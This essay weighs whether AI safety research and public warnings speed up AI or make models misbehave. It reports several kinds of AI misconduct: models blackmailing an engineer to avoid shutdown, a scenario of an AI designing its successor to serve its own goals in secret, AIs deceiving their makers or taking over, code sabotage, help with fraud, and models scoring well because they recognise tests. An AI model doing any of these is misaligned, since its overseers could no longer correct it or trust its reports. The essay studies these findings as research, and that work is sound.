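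Marks had a better argument about RLHF itself. Ngo had asked why someone who hoped to develop a more ambitious method, such as debate, would spend years on a simple one. Marks answered that you can't tell whether debate works until you know how far the simple method gets you. Otherwise, an experiment might seem to show that debate had made a model more truthful when human feedback alone had caused the improvement. Testing the simple method first is ordinary scientific practice, which justifies doing RLHF before debate, but it is a weaker justification for using RLHF to launch a product.

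Raemon, who took part in the same discussion, thought that companies will solve the safety problems that embarrass them or lose them customers without help from altruists, so safety researchers should work on the problems that nobody is paid to notice. He also doubted that solving the obvious problems early gains any time. If companies then release stronger models sooner, researchers get about as many months to study each new danger but less time to think beforehand. Another participant objected that a company can see enough of a problem to work on it long before the problem is obvious enough for the world to stop until someone has solved it. In the meantime, the company might do just enough to ship its product, so extra safety work could still matter.

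On this view, safety research with no commercial use should be the least likely to speed up AI. Interpretability is the usual example, and its defenders have challenged critics to name a single major advance in capabilities that depended on it. This is a good reason not to condemn all safety research because of RLHF. But Marks pointed out that many interpretability researchers think their field is full of illusory progress, and he considers practical applications a good way to tell which results are real. A finding that nobody can use to improve a model may therefore be either harmless or wrong.

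Marks also said he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his results make models more valuable, and he would have to argue with colleagues who want Anthropic to win the commercial race or fear speeding up its rivals. If other developers can't read about a safety method, it can make only Anthropic's models safer. Irving, who has since left DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly thought that safety research inside the companies both improved safety and sped up AI. He thought the case for doing it was often right, but he found it "uneasy to live in day to day".

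### The case for going faster now

Some safety researchers have defended accelerating AI because they worry about an overhang, which is unused potential, such as idle hardware or unspent money, that could make later progress abrupt. They argue that if people hold AI back while chips get cheaper and investors' money piles up, the eventual catch-up may be too sudden for anyone to manage. It might therefore be safer to use up the potential gradually, starting now.

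Christiano made this argument about both RLHF and investment. He compared neglected technology to "dry tinder", and thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI until they suddenly learned what it could do. He preferred that the training run for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers who had spent only $1 billion could still raise their spending very quickly. His argument is about how fast AI improves when it is close to being dangerous, and he accepts that dangerous AI will come sooner.

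Suppose serious scaling begins in 2020, the first alarming models appear in 2028, and truly dangerous ones appear in 2030. If scaling begins four years later, with better chips and eager investors, the alarming models might appear in 2030 and the dangerous ones in 2031. The delay postpones the dangerous models by a year, but it leaves people only one year instead of two to study the alarming ones. Anyone who thinks, as Amodei does, that the last months before powerful AI are worth far more than the early ones might reasonably prefer to start in 2020. These dates are invented, and with slightly different ones the delay would give people more time both overall and with alarming models.

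Ngo thinks the argument that an early push slows later progress was always slippery. In the simplest picture of progress, people who start earlier have done more by any later date. Christiano had argued that AI would gradually speed up AI research, which implies that an early push compounds. An early push can slow later progress only if something else is in short supply. But safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding of what AI could do, and some worked on getting AI researchers into the United States. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor was always whatever nobody in the movement had yet decided to work on.

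The last candidate was hardware, since factories for advanced chips take years to build. Ngo remembers Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress towards AGI would help to avoid a hardware overhang. Ngo stopped believing Altman meant this when he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Whatever Altman's motives, the boom that followed ChatGPT has brought heavy investment in chips, so the early start that was supposed to use up spare hardware has led the world to build far more.

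Many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion on existing chips. If it could, people who advanced AI software early to reduce a hardware overhang were bringing the explosion closer. Ngo doesn't expect such an explosion, but he points out that it is hard to take the idea seriously and also believe that advancing software early made AI safer. Marks, who disagreed with Ngo about much else, found this persuasive and called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

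Their agreement doesn't refute the argument completely. One reader insisted that it concerned only the rate of progress at a given level of capability, so an earlier arrival date is no objection to it. That is a fair reading of Christiano, but defenders then need to show that progress near the dangerous level is slower than it would have been after a later start, and there is little evidence of this in the record since ChatGPT.

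### Measuring safety separately

In a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much alignment and capabilities research overlap. They gave dozens of language models both ordinary tests and safety tests. They combined the ordinary scores into one measure of general capability, then calculated how closely the scores on each safety test correlated with it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable model always scored higher on that safety test.

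Scores on several popular safety tests had a correlation of around 0.8 with general capability. One of these tests was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common myths. A company could therefore make its next model bigger and announce that it had become more truthful, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. On other tests, including one of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on tests whose scores do not simply rise with capability.

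The models in that study are now old, and a correlation across many models doesn't show what a particular method does. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, even though Ouyang and colleagues had not made the model bigger. Scores on a test can generally rise with capability and still reflect a real improvement in safety.

RLHF also shows that Ren's method can miss research that speeds up AI by making more people willing to pay for a model, even if it doesn't raise the model's test scores. By this method, RLHF might look like nearly pure safety research, because it improved truthfulness while slightly lowering some ordinary scores. Yet it helped produce the chatbots that brought many billions of dollars into AI.

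### Automating safety research

Some safety researchers now hope to have AI do part of their work. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* asks whether models can speed up alignment research, and how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. To explore both questions, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme chose the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model stands in for the human supervisor and trains a stronger one. The aim is for the stronger model to perform as well as it can despite the supervisor's mistakes.

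Training a strong model with a weak supervisor is a sensible problem to give to a machine, because the experiments can produce a score. An automated researcher can try an idea, check the score and try again. Researchers can also train the strong model on correct answers and measure how far it falls short of that result when it learns from the weak supervisor.

But capabilities research works in much the same way as alignment research. A system that can think of a training method, write the code, run the experiment and understand the result can do so whether the experiment measures obedience or programming skill. Ngo imagines that if people had automated alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models were one of the biggest advances in capability since ChatGPT. He expects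 automated alignment research to speed up the intelligence explosion much more than supporters of automating it think.

Marks, one of those supporters, said that for the plan to work, each generation of AI must fail to take over, must not sabotage the safety work on the next generation, and must be good enough at that work to make the next generation safe too. He argued that if the plan has any chance of succeeding, even small improvements are valuable, such as making the next model slightly less likely to cheat its overseers. Ngo answered that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed. The OpenAI researcher who had objected to WebGPT was also doubtful about making models better at conceptual research so that they could help with alignment. He called the case for it "very tenuous" and wished the people working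 on it would stop.

Marks acknowledged that AI speeds up work with checkable results much more than the fuzzier work that safety often requires. An automated researcher can tell at once whether a new model solves more maths problems, but it may have no way to check whether the model would behave well if it had real power. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is 36 months away and the safety work will take 24, which leaves a year to spare. If automation doubles the speed of both, the safety work takes 12 months and dangerous AI arrives after 18, leaving six months to spare. If it triples the speed of capabilities research but only doubles the speed of safety research, both take 12 months and there is no time to spare.

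## Whether public warnings speed up the race

A writer who never trains a model could still speed up AI by changing what other people expect. If she convinces investors that machines will soon do most work, or convinces a government that a rival is about to build a superintelligence, they may spend money they would otherwise have kept. Critics accuse people who warn about AI of doing both. People race largely because of what they think others are about to do, so a warning about a race could make it worse. This weakens the defence that a warning only describes a danger that exists anyway, as a warning about an asteroid does.

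### Prophecies that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the problem with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it can't pay its depositors. So many depositors believe the rumour and queue for their money that within two days the bank really can't pay. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. Only in a footnote did he mention the opposite, a "suicidal" prophecy (now usually called self-defeating), which changes behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen.

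Another of Merton's examples was two nations that both believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Afterwards, the person who predicted the war cites it as proof that he was right.

By this definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at the start. If AI would have become very powerful anyway, people who predicted it may have brought the date forward, but their prediction wasn't self-fulfilling. "America and China are racing to build superintelligence" is a better candidate, since it could be false when people first say it and become true because they said it.

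A prophecy can also come true because people try to prevent it. The philosopher Karl Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). In the myth, a king hears that his son will kill him and abandons the baby, who grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel. Altman's wish to get to AI before Google resembles the king's response more than that of the bank's depositors.

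A prediction can help bring about what it predicts or help prevent it, depending on who hears it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank runs happen among trackers. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, so a forecast of a traffic jam may clear the road. A public warning about AI reaches both groups. A company that buys more chips because it expects its rivals to do so is a tracker, while a government that steps in because it expects every company to be reckless is behaving more like a hermit.

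### Why an accurate forecast proves nothing

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, asked whether anybody could publish a correct forecast of an event that the forecast itself would change. Grunberg and Modigliani dealt mainly with market prices, and Simon with election polls. They all concluded that a correct public forecast can exist if the outcome has upper and lower limits and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

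The simplest version of the idea is a straight line:

outcome = a + b × forecast

A simple model sets the outcome at a + bF, where F is the forecast, a is what would happen if nobody made a forecast, and b measures how people react to one. A higher forecast raises the outcome if b is positive and lowers it if b is negative. The forecast is accurate when F = a + bF, which gives F = a / (1 − b), as long as b isn't 1.

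Suppose that without a published forecast, AI would get 20 per cent of the world's research spending in 2035, and that each percentage point forecast adds half a point to that share. A forecast of 40 per cent would then add 20 points and prove accurate. Now suppose AI would get 60 per cent without a forecast, and each point forecast subtracts half a point. A forecast of 40 per cent would subtract 20 points and again prove accurate. The forecast doubles AI's share in the first case and cuts it by a third in the second, so we can't tell which effect a forecast had by checking whether it came true.

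A series of forecasts that come out too low also doesn't show whether forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose the forecaster in the first world begins by publishing 20 per cent, which would have been right if she had kept quiet. The outcome is then on course for 30 per cent. She raises her forecast to 30, and the outcome moves to 35. She raises it again to 35, and the outcome moves to 37.5. AI forecasters have also had to raise their predictions repeatedly, but this could be because their forecasts were feeding the trend or because they were simply too cautious.

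Real forecasters have a harder task than this one because they don't know b. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model need to know how far people will believe them, so a correct public forecast might exist without anyone finding it. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that, in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

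### The letter to Roosevelt

The best-known warning that helped produce what it warned about is a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, drafted it with Albert Einstein, who signed it. They warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. They recommended that the government keep in touch with American physicists and help speed up their experiments.

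Roosevelt set up a committee, and the United States eventually built the bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and by 1942 its army no longer expected a bomb in time to affect the war. In 1947 Einstein told Newsweek that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail.

The letter probably had less effect than its fame suggests. The committee began by spending about $6,000, and work was slow for two years. A 1941 British report concluding that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time for the war seems to have done more to persuade American officials. Without the letter, the American bomb would probably have come somewhat later, or perhaps at about the same time.

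Risk researchers can't be sure that saying less would slow the race, because secrecy can also alert rivals. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish their results on nuclear fission, and by 1940 American physicists had largely agreed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

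Warnings about AI differ from Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter in several ways. Szilard and Einstein asked the government to speed up the work, while most people who warn about superintelligence ask for it to slow down. They wrote privately to a head of state, and atomic bombs had no commercial market, so the American project depended on a few officials. AI companies sell to the public, including people who have never heard the warnings. The United States could also control an atomic bomb and use it to deter a German one, but a superintelligence that obeys nobody would not protect the country that built it.

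Some Americans have nevertheless taken the bomb project as a model. In 2024, a commission set up by Congress recommended that the government fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

### Race rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one, and thought either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they asked researchers to look for ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) gives one reason for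 concern, which is that people who believe they are in a race come to treat ethical considerations as "impediments".

Most of the people who first spread the idea of a race with China weren't worried about superintelligence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears date from 2017, when the Chinese government published its plan for AI. Defence contractors soon used those fears to ask for a larger military budget, and Mark Zuckerberg used them in the Senate in 2018 to argue against restricting technologies such as facial recognition. These people had their own reasons to talk about China, and would have done so even if nobody had written about AI risk.

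Altman warned about AI in 2015. By 2017 he was telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

Risk researchers had more influence on policy under President Biden. Transformer describes how three of their ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Some officials and advisers working on China policy had links to the field, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy funded two of the research centres that shaped the administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had a reason to leave this out, which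 makes this part of the account more credible.

The most important policy associated with this group was the export controls of October 2022, which limited China's access to advanced chips. It isn't obvious that these controls sped up AI development. They made it harder for China to compete in the supposed race, although they may also have convinced its leaders that the country needed its own chips. Amodei wanted tighter controls as part of a strategy in which allied democracies would scale up quickly while denying their rivals the chips to follow.

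The risk literature can be used this way because it describes the danger of superintelligence and the reward for building it first in nearly the same words. Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom among the writers who have argued that the first to reach superintelligence might be able to take over the world. Readers who think the machine will obey its maker see a reason to get there first, while those who think it won't obey anybody see a reason to stop. OpenAI's founders mostly drew the first conclusion, and governments probably find it the easier one to draw, since they are used to thinking about rivals.

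### Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI before he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay, in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and spent a good part of the essay on how to control it. But he also wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supplies to beat China. The essay is a clear case of a risk researcher calling for a race on safety grounds, because he argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety.

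Soon afterwards Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, which mainly buys shares in energy companies, chip makers and data centres. Transformer put its size in May 2026 at more than $1.5 billion. He therefore profits if people believe his forecast and act on it. This is a good reason to read the essay with suspicion, but the fund can't have sped AI up much. It is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres, and an investor who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company.

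If the essay did speed up AI development, it probably did so by influencing its readers. It was widely discussed in Washington, and the congressional commission made its recommendation only five months later. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner, since defence companies had already been warning about China for seven years.

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. In this detailed scenario, an American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company's leaders find evidence that their AI is deceiving them. In the "Race" ending, they carry on because they fear China, and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the "Slowdown" ending, they stop to build a safer system, and things turn out well. A critic in Perry World House's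 *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction".

Some critics say that scenarios like "AI 2027" encourage the race they describe. The complaint has some force, because China is a threat in both endings and America stays ahead in the good one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said that the "Slowdown" ending was not a recommendation, but readers may ignore that. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario and was worried. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In the scenario's bad ending, the same fear of China leads to extinction.

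Vance was probably worried about China before he read the scenario, though, so it may have given him a new worry without changing the old one. Anyone warning officials about a race would also probably have to mention the rival.

### Has the prophecy come true?

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing: the other side might win, the competition might start a war, and everyone might lose control of the AI. They add that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence and that America should avoid provoking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that holding back makes an opponent substantially less likely to race, and that racing may create a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

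Transformer gives the fullest evidence about China. The government's main plan for using AI concentrates on spreading it through ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power for one large project. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Much of the argument comes from a small group, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article and *Against racing to AGI* relies on him too. But Transformer also quotes China specialists who have reached similar conclusions. A secret Chinese project could exist without appearing in any plan.

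This evidence complicates the argument of the people who present it, because Americans have been talking about an AI race with China for nine years. If the Chinese government still isn't racing to AGI, that talk hasn't yet become self-fulfilling, at least on the Chinese side. It still could, and *Against racing to AGI* presents this as a risk rather than something that has happened.

The effects in America are easier to see. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for officials and companies citing national security as a reason to give up rules on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said it would let China take the lead. A Chinese participant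 at a conference in Shanghai said the Trump administration's talk of a race for "global dominance" made life harder for people in China who wanted safeguards.

But many of the Americans now using this rhetoric reject what risk researchers believe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. If nobody had warned about superintelligence, these men would still have had a rival to cite and regulations to oppose.

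Some risk researchers have tried to talk people out of racing. Katja Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that in a normal arms race one side can get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing may be the losing move. A 2026 post on the AI Impacts blog distinguishes a real race, in which each side does better by going faster, from a situation in which people are merely racing. Only a real race can justify endangering other people to win, or giving up on an agreement because the other side would never accept one. If warnings speed up AI development by spreading the idea of a race, warnings against racing should slow it down.

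### The hype charge

Other critics focus more on money. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims about its products but presents them as dangers. A critic who warns that a product will transform the world horribly repeats the company's claim that it will transform the world, and leaves the reader more impressed with the product. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects this with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about a "mind-control ray". Investors gave Meta money because they believed it could make people buy almost anything, and critics who warned of its irresistible power over people's minds repeated the sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to AI.

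Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a similar case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard the belief that AI will save the world and the belief that it will end the world as versions of the same view, because both assume AI will be enormously powerful. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an extract from a 2023 editorial in Nature, argues that talk of doomsday helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also argues that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists decide which risks people discuss.

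The argument that public warnings speed up the race combines two claims, that the danger is exaggerated and that describing it attracts money. Vinsel, Bender and Hanna concentrate on the first, which was easier to defend when models were weaker. The second could be true even if every warning is accurate. For example, a geologist who truthfully warns that a valley is full of gold, and that mining it will poison the river, may start a gold rush.

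The idea that expectations attract resources has some general support. A post for 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, mentions more than twenty years of research on how excitement about new technologies brings in money and people and creates pressure to move faster. Grba (2026) claims that speculation about AGI and the singularity drives what the AI industry does. But these claims are about expectations in general, and most expectations around AI come from people who are selling it.

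The strongest reply is that investors mostly respond to products and revenue. Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for about twenty years before ChatGPT, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014. Neither attracted nearly as much investment as ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves. Warnings did help DeepMind find its early backers, but by 2023, when the editorial appeared, ChatGPT was selling so well that investors had little need for Yudkowsky to tell them AI was important.

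The investors with the most at stake don't act as if warnings help them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047 and helped launch a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. If talk of doom reliably brought in money and prevented regulation, these investors would have little reason to spend so much opposing its political consequences. They may welcome the claims about AI's power and object only to the calls for regulation, but in that case the warnings still do them some harm.

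Defenders also point out that many of the people who warn about AI gain nothing from hype. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yudkowsky's institute wants governments to stop the companies altogether. This is a good answer to critics who call the warnings a marketing trick, but it doesn't show whether the warnings speed up the race, because they can attract just as much money when they are sincere.

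### What people do after hearing a warning

Warnings can change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI were developed unimpeded was 50 per cent. Afterwards it rose to 70 per cent, and of those who answered, 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. But an audience whose median estimate was already 50 per cent is hardly typical of the public, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new beliefs lasted.

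Better experiments exist on the narrower question of whether talk of doomsday distracts the public from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the claim of distraction, but it doesn't show whether such talk attracts investment.

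We know less about which policies people want once they are worried. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulating it. That fits the defenders' view that warnings create demand for restraint. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, found that people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

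The two results are compatible. Somebody who thinks AI is dangerous may want both rules for companies at home and AI weapons that match those of other countries, which is roughly what many governments say they want. But both findings are only correlations. People who think AI is powerful may be more likely both to fear it and to want it for their army, even if no warning changed their minds.

None of these studies measured investment, hiring or the pace of research, and no experiment seems to have done so. To estimate b, somebody would have to give different messages to randomly chosen investors, engineers or officials and record how they then spent their money and time. The average reader of *Superintelligence* did little in response, but two of its readers started OpenAI, so even a large experiment might miss the most important effect because it could come from only a few people.

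## Whether writing about and testing for dangerous behaviour produces it

Critics also accuse people who study dangerous behaviour in AI of helping to create it. Language models learn from text, including papers, essays and stories in which AIs lie to people or escape from them. Researchers also give models the chance to do dangerous things in tests, and in 2026 some of those tests reached real computer systems. If the critics are right, risk researchers could make the results of AI worse even if they have no effect on how fast it develops.

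### How a model could learn from warnings

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training, which includes methods such as RLHF, then turns it into an assistant. After pretraining alone, a model can continue almost any kind of document. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the most likely continuation depends partly on how AI assistants behave in its training text, and in a good deal of that text they deceive their makers.

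A language model may not need an example of dangerous behaviour to copy, because models can learn a plain statement in training and apply it in a different setting. A model trained on many essays predicting that advanced AIs will resist shutdown might therefore resist shutdown itself, even if none of the essays describes an AI doing so.

In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". He thought that training a powerful model on a blog post saying such models will probably have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Such a prediction would directly affect the model it describes, whereas the rumour about Merton's bank did its damage through the depositors who believed it. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on small ones before an AI company tried the best remedies at full scale.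 In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model trained on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

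The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with those about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. They replaced the removed documents, about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, with repeats of the rest. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus invented documents, written by AI in the style of research papers, news reports, film plots and so on. Some of these documents show an AI doing the wrong thing in a high-stakes situation, and others show it doing the right thing.

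The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a better and a worse action to choose from. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from blog posts, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. One, based on *AI 2027*, asks the model to design its own successor. The model can design it to follow the developers' goals or to secretly serve the model's own. The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, from the textbook, had no matching documents, so they test whether what the models learned from the documents carries over to other situations.

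The table shows how often each model chose the worse action. For the last column, the models had been through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Matching questions | Textbook questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
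| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing the text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on the matching questions, which supports Turner's hypothesis. But adding bad examples throughout training raised it by only six points and made no difference on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to train out later. Bad examples added at the very end had a much larger effect, though less than a third of it remained after post-training.

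Part of the 14-point improvement, from 45 per cent to 31, may come from the ordinary model choosing answers by their position in the list rather than their content. That model had the strongest tendency to do this, and because the researchers gave every question in both orders, the tendency would pull its score towards the 50 per cent expected from chance. Its 45 per cent is close to that. Chance can't explain the 74 per cent, or the 68 per cent on questions without matching documents, and these figures seem to be the best evidence that text about bad AIs can make a model choose badly.

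Picking a letter in a quiz is also very different from deceiving someone. The models were far too weak for realistic tests, and the researchers couldn't afford to train several copies of each to see how much the results varied by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than what AI companies use. But post-training may hide what a model learned earlier without replacing it. The forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards the rates they had before post-training.

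The filter removed novels, news and safety papers together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from each. This is the biggest problem with blaming risk researchers for the effect. Without them, the web would still contain many stories about dangerous fictional AIs such as HAL 9000.

### OpenAI's partly failed replication

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained one copy on about 230,000 of Tice's good documents, another on as many of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

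On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three did much better than Tice's models. The order did not hold in tests that looked less like the documents. The copy trained on bad documents did about as well as the copy trained on good ones on most tests of ordinary conversation, though it did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing and worse in a scenario that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone. In tests where the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

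Strangely, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well on every conversation test as the copy that had seen neither set. Korbak and colleagues had no good explanation. They guessed that any text about AI misbehaviour, good or bad, might make the subject more prominent to the model and help it learn better behaviour later. Or the documents may have taught the models to recognise a test, which would improve their scores without improving their behaviour.

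These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few more alarming essays will corrupt a frontier model. They are weaker evidence against Turner's hypothesis as a whole, because all three copies had already trained on ordinary web text, including years of warnings and science fiction. The experiment tested the effect of adding more such text late in training. To measure the effect of the warnings and fiction already there, OpenAI would have had to train a model of this size without them, which nobody seems to have tried.

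### Anthropic and the blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported that in simulations with fictional people, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had seen no evidence of this in real use.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a lack of safety training for situations like the blackmail test. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

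They had some evidence for this. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if its safety training were tied to the character called Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement training. Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, perhaps because their models were too small to apply the stories' lessons to high-stakes decisions.

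But good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories didn't cause the problem. The researchers trained the model on a small set of conversations in which a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. This cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent without any stories about AIs, and worked about as well as training on a much larger set of examples resembling the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that Claude had "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and none of the experiments they describe removed science fiction from pretraining.

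Anthropic made a stronger claim in public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Silicon Canals rightly objected that the research gives no factual basis for holding novelists responsible. The research is no better a basis for blaming risk researchers. Anthropic chose the training text and designed the safety training that left the gap, so it had a reason to prefer an explanation that shifts attention to other people's writing.

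Publishing a test can make it harder to discover how badly models behave, even if it doesn't make them behave worse. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that its later models may have seen descriptions of the blackmail test in pretraining. Their very low scores on it may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the test. In the 2025 study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

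Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found four other kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so the low blackmail scores don't mean the wider problem has gone away.

### Good examples or silence

If writing about dangerous AI does make models somewhat worse, one remedy is for people to stop writing about it. Defenders of such writing usually answer that one more essay adds very little to the text that models train on. Each of Parfit's torturers, who adds only imperceptibly to a victim's pain, could make a similar excuse. The excuse is more convincing for writers because the novels, films and news reports would remain even if every risk researcher stopped writing.

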